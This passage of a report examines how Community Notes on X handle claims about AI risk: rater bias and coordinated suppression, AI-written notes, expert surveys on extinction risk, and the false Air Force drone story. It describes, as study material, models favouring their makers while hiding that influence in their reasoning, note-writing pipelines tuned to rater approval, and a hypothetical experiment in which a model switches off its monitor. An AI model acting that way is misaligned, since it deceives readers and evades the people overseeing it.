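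Hiding a note is in principle easier than getting one published, because publication needs support from both sides and obstruction needs only one. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) simulated raters and notes, so they knew in advance which notes were helpful. The algorithm suppressed a substantial share of the helpful notes and was very sensitive to rater bias. When 5–20% of raters were bad, they could suppress the helpful notes they targeted. The study does not show whether groups on X have done this, and simulated raters may be more disciplined than real ones.

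Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* identified five accounts that worked together during the 2024 British election, apparently to protect 84 tweets by the Conservative Party, its candidates and the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. They filed "no note needed" (NNN) notes on the tweets, sometimes with identical wording, and voted against 97% of the corrective notes. An unusually high proportion of the notes that had been visible on those tweets then lost Helpful status.

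Indicator could not establish who ran the accounts, and it acknowledges that some of their arguments were right and some of their attempts failed. The effect is also hard to isolate, because about 30% of displayed notes disappear anyway and other Conservative supporters were presumably voting against the same notes independently. Still, more of these notes disappeared than usual, and five people is far fewer than a political party could organize.

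Small groups matter more because a few contributors do much of the rating and writing. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026), which covers the public record from 2021 to 2025, found that the share of ratings from the most active users grew over time before levelling off. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 1% of contributors with writing privileges had written 31.2% of all notes. On a neglected subject, a few committed people could easily make up a large share of a note's raters without breaking any rules.

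### Is AI risk a partisan subject?

Crowd fact-checking of posts about AI risk could fail in either of two ways, depending on whether the subject divides the parties. If it does, accurate notes may stall as they did in Los Angeles. If it does not, notes will find agreement more easily, but that agreement will be weaker evidence of accuracy because neither party has a particular motive to look for mistakes.

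Until recently, liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned that AI would end humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives had this concern in 2023. By September 2026, the figure had risen to 61% among liberals and was 44% among conservatives. Another survey from that month, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious.

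Opinions of AI companies have also split by party. The Washington Times (2026), citing the Axios Harris ranking of corporate reputations, reports that Republicans and Democrats viewed these companies about equally favourably in 2024. Since then, Republicans' views have become more favourable and Democrats' much less favourable.

The parties are closer on what to do about AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate it. Respondents also said whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Donald Trump. The gap between the parties was very large on AI regulation, at 65 points, but it was the smallest of any issue tested. The gap was 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy.

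Other polls found majorities too large to come from one party. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In an AP-NORC poll covered in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), 64% said AI was developing too fast. Neither party has a clear advantage on the issue yet. When Fox News (2026) asked voters in April which party would handle AI better, 51% chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error.

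Most people also don't care much about AI risk. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of registered voters thought human extinction because of AI was likely, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Notes on a subject that few people vote on probably attract few raters with a strong partisan reason to inspect them.

A rough calculation shows how a gap of this size might affect Note C, which said that the laboratory "told the model to do it". Suppose that 60% of raters who worry about AI ending humanity would find the note helpful, and 90% of those who don't. With YouGov's 2026 figures, about 72% of liberals and 77% of conservatives would find it helpful. The note's intercept would then be about 0.44, high enough for X to publish it. The share of liberals who found it helpful would have to fall below about 63% to prevent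 publication.

The 60% and 90% figures are invented, and X's raters are volunteers from many countries, not a sample of the American public. But the example suggests that opinion on AI has moved towards a partisan split, though not yet so far that one side would routinely block such a note. Ratings on X are consistent with this. On Andreou and Sirivianos's scale of political division, notes on AI and technology averaged 0.28, compared with 0.50 for elections and 0.53 for immigration. Those ratings predate the September polls, however, and many of the notes only identify fake images.

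For now, raters are more likely to agree too easily on an AI-risk note that few of them can judge than to deadlock over it. That could change from one post to the next, depending largely on who is posting. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data, 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of X's axis, and 94.6% of notes on posts by Democratic members fell on the other. If a researcher posts the result of the simulated-office experiment, raters may consider only whether a note sounds right. If a senator posts the same result to demand a law that the other party opposes, raters could deadlock even over a note that only corrects the count from 37 to 27.

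## Notes written by language models

Language models now write more than half of the notes that X displays. People still do all the rating, and the same scoring rule applies to every note, but software increasingly determines which notes they rate. This matters most on subjects where few raters can tell a sound note from one that is only well written.

### From draft to rating

X admitted the first AI note writer in September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company that makes Grok, describe the system in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. A developer's program fetches posts that readers have flagged, either through a formal request or by asking Grok whether a post is true. The program researches a post, drafts a note and submits it. Contributors see that the note is labeled as AI-generated and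 rate it like any other.

A new account must first pass an automatic test on its 50 most recent notes, though the test doesn't establish whether they are true. At least 95% must have working links, and a classifier must find at least 98% free of abuse. A second classifier, trained on past ratings and outcomes, then estimates whether people would find enough of the notes helpful.

After that, an account's daily limit depends on its "hit rate", which is its Helpful notes minus its Not Helpful notes, divided by all the notes that count. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. This gives developers a strong reason to avoid difficult subjects. If an account with a hit rate of 20% moved half its notes to harder posts and scored 5% on those, its overall rate would fall to 12.5% and its limit to 125 notes a day.

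X's own program, the Community Writer, is by far the largest. It first predicts which posts are likely to end up with a Helpful note and drops most of the others. Two versions of Grok, one trained on what raters have liked before, research the remaining posts and write drafts. Another customised Grok model predicts whether raters will approve each draft, and further filters compare the draft with recent failures and check its sources against images in the post. After submitting a note, the program monitors its ratings and may delete it after as few as three. In June 2026, the program produced about 240,000 drafts and submitted roughly one in six, of which about 3,600 became Helpful.

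Nearly every stage of this process selects notes that raters are expected to approve, and expected approval is a good guide to accuracy only when raters can check the note. The Supernotes experiment had the same weakness, but it produced only 100 notes for recruited participants.

### A live trial on X

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested their own automated note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They used Grok to search the web and X for evidence, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to decide whether a post needed a note and, if so, to write it. The program published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared these with 1,332 human-written notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 contributors.

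The AI notes got better ratings from every political group, though the advantage was smallest on the right.

| Raters | Average share who found AI notes helpful | Average share who found human notes helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

Yet X displayed only 13.1% of the AI notes, compared with 18.0% of the human ones. Li and Bakker attribute the gap to timing. Their program had to wait until enough readers had flagged a post, so people often wrote their notes first. The typical AI note received 22 ratings and the typical human note 51, and X's formula puts notes with fewer ratings at a disadvantage.

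To remove this disadvantage, the researchers kept only the ratings of people who had rated every note on a post and ran X's scoring method again. The AI notes now averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. The difference is statistically significant but small, and both averages are far below the 0.40 needed for publication. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, the two ratings were equal 71% of the time. In the remaining comparisons, the AI note got the higher rating 54.4% of the time.

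Li and Bakker's program wrote notes that people liked at least as much as human ones, and probably a little more. Li and Bakker did not have anyone check the notes for accuracy. The program's advantage was largest on health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful, and there was little or none on posts about AI-generated content, where it lacked detection tools. A new safety experiment has few established sources, so the results on health are a poor guide to how such a program would handle it.

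### What the R Street figures measure

A much larger comparison, R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, covers 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. The 24 active AI accounts wrote 31,464 of them. X gave Helpful status to 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human notes. Among notes that received a verdict either way, 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human notes were Helpful. This second figure measures raters' approval rather than accuracy and leaves out about 80% of the AI notes, though R Street treats it as a measure of quality.

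The first comparison is also biased in favor of the AI accounts. They can only submit notes that call a post misleading, whereas 17.6% of the human notes called the post not misleading and so could never become Helpful. Without those notes, the human rate would be about 10.8%.

The choice of posts probably explains much of the remaining gap. AI accounts pick from posts that readers have already flagged, while people may write about anything. In Li and Bakker's trial, where both wrote about flagged posts, 18.0% of the human notes were published, the same as the rate for AI accounts in R Street's data.

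Raters gave the reason "note not needed" in 50.6% of their "not helpful" ratings of AI notes, compared with 42.4% for human notes. Some of the rejected notes were correct but missed the point of the post. In one case, an AI account corrected the origin of a meme character when the post was a joke. Posts about AI risk often use thought experiments and sarcasm, so a program that reads them literally could easily make the same mistake.

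R Street, a think tank that favours limited government, uses these figures to argue against European-style rules on content moderation and for a federal law that would override state regulation of AI used for moderation and fact-checking. It also wants to keep Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. Part of its case is that small operators, often individuals, ran the most productive AI accounts and would struggle to comply with state rules. But R Street acknowledges in the same study that it could not determine who ran the accounts.

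### Who runs the dominant accounts

In May 2026, Indicator reported that a handful of anonymous AI accounts were writing half of all visible notes, and described the people behind such accounts as hobbyists and researchers. *Briefing*, an article DiResta (2026) wrote with Indicator's editors, corrected that description in October. A paper, published code and a thread by Baxter had revealed that X ran the six accounts that wrote most of the AI notes.

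| Period | Accounts counted | Share of displayed notes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 to March 2026 | 24 AI accounts | 13.9% | R Street |
| First three weeks of May 2026 | Eight AI accounts | 50.3% | Indicator |
| June 2026 | X's Community Writer | 52% | Miller and colleagues |
| September 2026 | X's six Community Writer accounts | 55% | DiResta |

The September figure is a minimum for AI as a whole, because other developers' accounts wrote some of the remaining notes. Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker* tracks the total, including notes that AI and people wrote together. R Street had expected AI to write 10–20% of all proposed notes by the middle of 2026, but the Community Writer alone wrote 41% in June.

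Miller and colleagues say that the Community Writer uses the same public interface as everyone else and faces the same limits. DiResta argues that X still has advantages few outsiders could match. It runs its own models and can search X without paying, while an independent developer has to buy access to Grok or to X's data. Counting deleted notes, about 9% of the Community Writer's notes become Helpful, a rate similar to that of other leading AI accounts, so its dominance seems to come more from volume and speed than from better notes.

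That dominance seems at odds with the programme's original aim of taking such decisions away from the company. Raters can still reject anything X's software writes, which is a real check, but they can approve only notes that have been proposed. Of the posts with a Helpful note in June, 42% had no note proposed by a human. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people saw the AI note, liked it and felt no need to write another. Some may also have lacked the time to write one, or not known what was wrong with the post.

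Human writers still matter, because no AI account had proposed a note on 30% of the posts that had a Helpful note. Miller and colleagues say that human notes often do well on fast-moving topics and those that need "nuanced awareness". A dispute over a new AI experiment fits that description fairly well.

### Two builders' experience

DiResta also built an AI writer for the 2026 midterms. Several models sort the requests, draft notes and check one another's work, and DiResta approves each note before submission. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes finding the facts as the first difficulty. State and local government websites often block automated visitors, and officials may explain an incident in a social media post that the program can't open. The program then has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to repeat the explanation elsewhere.

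The second difficulty is getting raters to agree. AI accounts also proposed notes on the false Los Angeles vote count, and those failed along with the human ones. Better drafting evidently couldn't persuade raters who rejected the facts.

For language models writing notes on AI risk, finding the facts may be a bigger problem than partisanship. A laboratory's report is usually easy to retrieve, but much of the criticism from other researchers appears on X, where independent developers must pay to search. A program that finds the report but misses the criticism will tend to repeat the laboratory's interpretation. X's own note-writing program can read the criticism if it has been posted by the time the program writes its note.

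Nathan Young built the program that wrote the first AI note raters approved. He explains in *World's First AI Community Note* that the program sent each post to Perplexity, an AI search service, and gave the results to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to write the note. Young says that Claude "loves to say that something didn't happen" after seeing only a small sample of the evidence.

Young therefore instructs the model not to mention a lack of evidence unless the linked source does. In an example about the August 2025 rumours that President Trump had died, the bad note calls the rumours false, while the good note says that Trump was seen golfing on 29 August, links to a report and lets readers draw the conclusion. Young also added a filter that looks for notes describing what did happen, but found the tendency hard to remove.

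The same habit could produce misleading notes on technical subjects. Suppose a program finds three news articles about the simulated-office experiment, none of which mentions the logs in the paper's appendix. It might write that there is no evidence the model switched off its monitor. That note would play down the finding, and raters who had read only the same three articles would have little reason to object. Young's report covers one early program that used an older model, so it can't show how often current programs make this mistake.

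### When AI writes about AI

A language model's maker has an obvious stake in notes about AI risk, which it lacks on most other subjects. The Community Writer runs on Grok, whose maker competes with the laboratories that publish many of the disputed experiments. The company would benefit from a note that plays down a dangerous result about Grok, and might benefit from one that plays up a dangerous result about a rival's model. No study has tested whether such interests affect Community Notes, but two have tested whether models favour their makers in other tasks.

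In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Other models graded how favourable each answer was. The researchers measured how much more favourable each company's models were to their own maker, after allowing for differences between stories and between models. A score of 1 means total favour for the maker and total disfavour for the other companies, and 0 means no favouritism.

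Grok models scored highest, at 0.15, followed by DeepSeek's at 0.08, Anthropic's at 0.05 and OpenAI's at 0.04. The study found no evidence of favouritism in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. The Grok models tested included Grok 4.20, which the Community Writer uses. In each of the four companies whose models showed favouritism, the newest model showed the least, although Finke and Casper warn that newer models may simply be better at recognising a test.

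In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) studied a claim closer to those at issue in this report. They showed models a post arguing that language models will not lead to artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most tasks, and asked how likely language models were to lead to it. They changed only which AI company the post tagged, which should not affect the forecast. Two Claude models gave answers more favourable to the technology when the post tagged Anthropic, and their reasoning mostly did not disclose the influence. OpenAI's models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google.

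These results make a conflict of interest plausible, but they don't show one in notes. A 280-character note with a source leaves less room for spin than an open-ended answer. Training on raters' preferences might weaken a model's bias towards its maker, but it might also leave that bias intact where raters don't notice it. Bridging offers little protection, because a bias towards one AI company may not divide raters along party lines.

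A developer's backers can have a stake as well. Young thanks Jaan Tallinn, an investor who has long funded work on the dangers of advanced AI, for supporting the project. There is no evidence in Young's account that this affected any note, but a writer could lean towards alarm as easily as towards reassurance.

The other untested concern is that notes may share the same errors. Grok models write the Community Writer's drafts and predict which ones raters will like, so a misconception built into Grok could pass through both stages. Li and Bakker's notes came from an OpenAI model, but they also depended on Grok, which gathered the evidence. Some human writers rely on it too, and 2.6% of the human notes in Li and Bakker's trial linked to Grok's account on X. If Grok misinterpreted the simulated-office experiment, several notes might repeat the error, and a rater who asked Grok to check them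 could get the same wrong answer.

Researchers could test both concerns for fairly little money. They could give several AI writers the same post about an experiment, change only the name of the laboratory, and ask specialists who disagree about the result to grade the notes without knowing which model wrote them. If the notes changed with the laboratory's name, that would reveal favouritism. If writers built on different models made the same mistakes, adding more writers would do little to protect readers.

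## How far experts disagree about AI risk, and what structured methods have achieved

Someone writing a note about AI researchers' views on how dangerous AI is could find several different, accurate answers in a single survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The research group AI Impacts ran the survey in October 2023, writing to everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. Of the 18,459 researchers with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) took part.

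### One survey, several headline figures

Almost every participant divided 100% among five possible long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", on the assumption that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each participant also received one of three more direct questions at random. The shares in the last column come from the 2025 journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

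| How likely is it that ... | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the long-run outcome will be "extremely bad", if machines outdo people at every task? | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| they will do so within 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
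| human inability to control advanced AI will cause it? | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

On the question about extinction or disempowerment with no time limit, the median answer was 5%, so at least half the researchers gave 5% or less. Yet 47% gave 10% or more, which leaves at most about 3% who gave a figure in between. The mean is much higher than the median because some researchers gave very large numbers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the answers ran from 0% to 100%. The middle half of them covered 19 percentage points, so at least a quarter of the researchers gave 19% or more.

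A post could therefore accurately report, from the same 1,321 answers, that the typical AI researcher puts the risk at 5%, that the average answer is 16%, or that nearly half of researchers put it at 10% or more. A note that "corrected" one of these figures with another would also be accurate, but it would wrongly imply that the post was mistaken.

Wording also changes the answers. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet researchers asked about loss of control gave a median of 10%, compared with 5% for those asked about AI advances in general. The 2022 survey produced the same gap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Naming a cause may raise estimates by making the outcome easier to imagine.

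Grace and colleagues cite a far more extreme case, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed nearly a million-fold depending on how researchers asked the question. The low estimates came from people who had first seen the odds of rare events, such as death by lightning. Grace, in *FAQ*, doubts that the AI researchers' 5% estimate reflects a belief that the risk is tiny, because someone who meant 0.0001% would more naturally type 0 or 1 than 5.

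Grace concedes that the questions combine extinction with permanent disempowerment, and that some participants wrote about outcomes other than extinction. A post that reports "a 5% risk of extinction" is therefore more specific than the answers justify.

Critics have also suggested that worried researchers were more likely to take part. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and AI Impacts offered everyone $50. Participants who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so that figure was not produced by people already interested in the subject. Nobody knows how the 85% who did not take part would have answered, but they would have to differ a great deal from similar colleagues to change the overall result.

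The same survey also supports more reassuring posts. About 68% of participants thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. AI Impacts also asked 671 of them how far other people's concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research, and 55% said to a large extent or almost entirely. But 48% of the participants who thought good outcomes more likely still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

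### Different experts and different questions

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction depend heavily on who is asked. Grace and colleagues report the median estimates for extinction by 2100 from a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The median was 0.38% among superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, 3% among AI experts, and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk.

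People who seek out the subject can give much higher figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard, asked a version of the AI Impacts question before the event, gave a mean answer of 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 16.2%. The audience chose to attend and answered more than two years after the researchers, so the gap shows little about how researchers' views have changed. In a 2025 survey of forecasters, three quarters gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of over 10%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes these forecasters as mostly junior AI professionals.

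AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024, but in October 2025 Grace still described the results as "coming soon". For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 about nearer-term and less extreme harms, using the Delphi method. Over three rounds, experts gave ratings and reasons anonymously, saw what others had written and could revise their answers. This is meant to remove disagreements caused only by different readings of a question.

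For 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 was at least 10%, assuming organisations and governments continue as they are. The estimate was 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or designing weapons. But "catastrophe" here includes any harm above $100 billion in financial losses or a million deaths. A post saying that experts see a one-in-five chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 would match the study, but many readers would picture something much worse than what the experts rated. The estimates for the 18 risks also can't be added up, because one disaster could count under several of them.

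The Delphi rounds produced agreement mainly at the extremes. Saeri and colleagues defined consensus as 90% of experts being within one point of the median on a five-point scale. Experts reached consensus on 81% of the judgements that a group was "extremely vulnerable" to a risk, but on only 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" judgements. They also differed on which risks worried them most, with the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, among the top three concerns of 26.8% of experts.

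### What prominent researchers say in public

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023, says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most celebrated AI researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement is a single sentence that gives no probability, date or policy, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both sign it. The signatures are strong evidence that some serious researchers worry about extinction, but they can't show how many do.

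Some researchers have since become more specific. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and safely, warned in September of a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of it in the very near term. Hinton told the BBC it was "not unreasonable" to put the risk of human extinction at 10%. That is twice the median in the AI Impacts survey, but nearly half of the researchers surveyed put the risk of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more.

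Yann LeCun is probably the best-known sceptic. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) lists leading figures' predictions of when AI will match people across most tasks. LeCun gave the latest dates, 2040 to 2050 or beyond, in interviews in 2025. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI gave dates between 2026 and 2029. These predictions are about timing rather than danger, and someone who expects such AI late could still fear it.

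### Panels whose forecasts can be scored

LeCun's dates look less unusual beside those of a wider group. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In April and May 2026, it asked them about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a top-10% professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

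According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert's date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039 and a three-in-four chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

A post or note might naturally summarize this as "Experts expect AGI by 2050", which leaves out the assumption that AGI will arrive this century. If the chance of AGI this century is 80%, and the chance that it would then arrive by 2050 is 50%, the overall chance by 2050 is only about 40%. The question is also about what the panel will agree on, which might differ from what is true. The Forecasting Research Institute had already revised *Introducing LEAP* after readers objected to how it presented another question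 about the panel's future opinion. Since forecasting specialists can lose such a distinction in a summary, a volunteer writing a 280-character note could easily do the same.

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that roughly half of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from the uncertainty each expert expressed. So even if all the experts adopted the same forecast, it would probably still cover a wide range of outcomes.

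These forecasts can later turn out right or wrong, unlike a note's Helpful status. The panel's median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. Before the survey closed, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* likewise found that AI was improving faster on benchmarks than most of the panel had expected.

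Those errors are a reason to suspect that the panel's dates for AGI are too late. They are weaker evidence about extinction, since a forecaster can underestimate how fast AI will progress and still be right that people will keep it under control.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 "concerned" and 11 "sceptical" participants to find out why they disagreed about AI risk (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*). The concerned participants were all experts in relevant fields, recruited through the wider effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts, so the groups differed in their kind of expertise as well as their opinions.

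It followed the institute's 2022 tournament, where some people who say they took part found the debate limited. One wrote in the comments at Astral Codex Ten that only about a third of their group had joined the discussion. This time, participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

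| Median estimate | Sceptical | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, before the discussions | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after the discussions | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI exceeds people at more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | Year 2450 | Year 2045 |
| AI causes extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

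Even after this work, the concerned group's estimate of catastrophe was more than 160 times the sceptics'. Many participants who changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. Beliefs can be hard to change in other fields too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had tried adversarial collaboration in their own fields reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated.

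The discussions did better at locating the disagreement. Both groups expected very capable AI this century, and their estimates of severe harm over a thousand years were fairly close. They differed over how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These differences came from different starting points. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones.

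Ignorance doesn't explain much of the gap between these two groups, because each could summarise the other's arguments well. It may matter more among AI researchers generally, since *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many highly skilled AI experts had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. But in the AI Impacts survey, people who had thought a lot about the subject gave estimates that were similar to, or only somewhat higher than, those of people who had not, so more reading would probably not make researchers agree.

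The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. A yes would worry the sceptics, who generally distrusted theoretical arguments but said they would respond to real demonstrations, while a no would reassure the concerned group. Allowing for both possibilities, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-point gap by only about 1.2 percentage points.

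In the invented post about the simulated office, an AI model switches off its monitor. That is close to the kind of evidence both groups wanted, so it matters whether a note describes the experiment correctly. But if a finding as significant as METR's would close about 5% of the gap, even an accurate note on a single experiment can't settle whether AI threatens humanity.

### Compared with rating a note

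The groups spent an estimated 1,200 hours in total on one disagreement, based on each group's median hours multiplied by its 11 members. The typical human-written note in Li and Bakker's trial received 51 ratings. If each rater spent 36 seconds, as Allen and colleagues' participants did on each article, they would have spent about half an hour in total.

| | Adversarial collaboration | Note on X |
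|---|---|---|
| How it identifies the sides | By their views on AI risk | By past ratings on every subject |
| Who takes part | 13 experts and nine superforecasters | Anonymous volunteers of unknown expertise |
| Time per person | Median of 31 or 80 hours | No minimum |
| What it produces | Each side's estimates and the questions that divide them | A note that readers see or don't see |

No platform could spend 1,200 hours on every disputed post, and a post with an old photograph wouldn't need that much time. More importantly, the two methods handle disagreement differently. Rosenberg and colleagues could still publish two estimates and explain the gap between them when the 22 participants failed to agree, whereas X doesn't show readers the note when raters fail to agree. Raters can tick reasons for rejecting a note, but X doesn't ask them what evidence would change their minds.

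A published note also shows everyone the same text, which works better for correcting a wrong date than for conveying a range of opinion. Even a single probability can leave out how much is unknown. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die that is known to have a star on one side and might have one on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six. CSET recommends reporting both a lower and an upper bound for AI risk, where ignorance matters more than randomness.

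A note has room to do this. For example, its writer could write, "In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the risk of human extinction or similar disempowerment at 5%, but 47% put it at 10% or more." That takes about half of the 280 characters and needs only one link. Concerned and sceptical researchers could both accept it because it reports their disagreement without taking a side.

X's raters would not be checking it for that kind of fairness, though, and people who know the field might catch omissions that the raters miss. When the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration summarised the concerned group's position, one reader of the results noticed that they had left out the first point on that group's list, which was that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right.

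## Notes proposed on claims about AI risk

Contributors have already tried to correct posts about a supposed AI accident, what AI researchers believe, and what safety experiments found. A manual search of Birdwatch Archive, an independent website that copies X's public data, found 17 such notes from April 2023 to January 2025.

These are case reports, so they can't show how often anything happens. The archive gives a status for only five of the 17 notes, and X may have revised each status later. For the others, it has a list of times when people rated the note, or a few individual ratings. The lists can contain duplicates: the page for a May 2023 note, which explains that a post was satire about AI worries, lists each of its four ratings twice.

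The site can no longer reliably display the original posts, so a reader can check whether a note was accurate but often cannot check whether the post deserved it. All 17 notes predate X's official AI note writers and therefore show how volunteers handled the subject before software began writing most of the displayed notes.

### The drone that "killed" its operator

In June 2023, posts on X reported that an AI-controlled drone had killed its operator in a US Air Force simulation. The story came from remarks by Tucker Hamilton, an Air Force colonel. He then said that the scenario was a thought experiment from outside the Air Force and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation.

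Three contributors each wrote a note on a different post. The first quoted the Air Force's denial. The second said that Hamilton "admitted he misspoke" and that nobody had trained a system or run a simulation. The third reported Hamilton's explanation. The archive records the status of all three notes at 02:12 on 3 June (all times are UTC).

| Note | Proposed on 2 June | Ratings by 02:12 on 3 June | Ratings listed in total | Status at 02:12 |
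|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force denial | 05:28 | 26 | 29 | Needs More Ratings, after a spell as Helpful |
| "Admitted he misspoke" | 13:42 | 9 | 10 | Needs More Ratings |
| Hamilton's explanation | 21:48 | 14 | 49 | Needs More Ratings |

The first note was written about four hours after the post it corrected, based on the time of posting that X encodes in each post's ID number. The note reached Helpful status 14 hours and 13 minutes later. Readers waited about 18 hours for the correction, slightly longer than usual.

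About six and a half hours later, the note was back in Needs More Ratings. All three notes have the same status time, to the millisecond, although the other two had never had a different status. The time therefore seems to mark a batch run in which X's software rescored many notes. The first note may have lost its status in that run or in an earlier one that the archive doesn't record.

Only three people rated the first note between its promotion and 02:12, so a large campaign against it is unlikely. A single "not helpful" rating could have been enough. By Laprevotte's approximation of X's formula, a note that has just reached 0.40 with 23 ratings falls to about 0.38 if one neutral rater marks it "not helpful". That approximation describes the scoring used in 2025 and 2026, and the archive's list doesn't show how the three people voted. The software may also have revised its estimates of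 earlier raters' viewpoints.

The note with 49 ratings received 35 of them after the recorded status, and X may well have displayed it later. The rating count therefore doesn't show that many raters examined the note and declined to publish it.

All three writers were right that the simulation never took place, but they differed over whose mistake it was. The Air Force thought people had taken Hamilton's comments out of context, while the second writer said Hamilton had accepted the blame. Claims about events are usually the easiest to settle, but in this case there was no log to link to. The evidence that nothing had happened was the word of the organisation that would have run the simulation, which a rater who distrusts the military might reasonably doubt. Still, Hamilton was the source of the story, and there was little reason to believe it once Hamilton withdrew it.

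The correction does not show that such a drone would be safe. A thought experiment is poor evidence that a real system would be either safe or dangerous. The three notes are better because none of their writers claimed otherwise.

### What AI researchers believe

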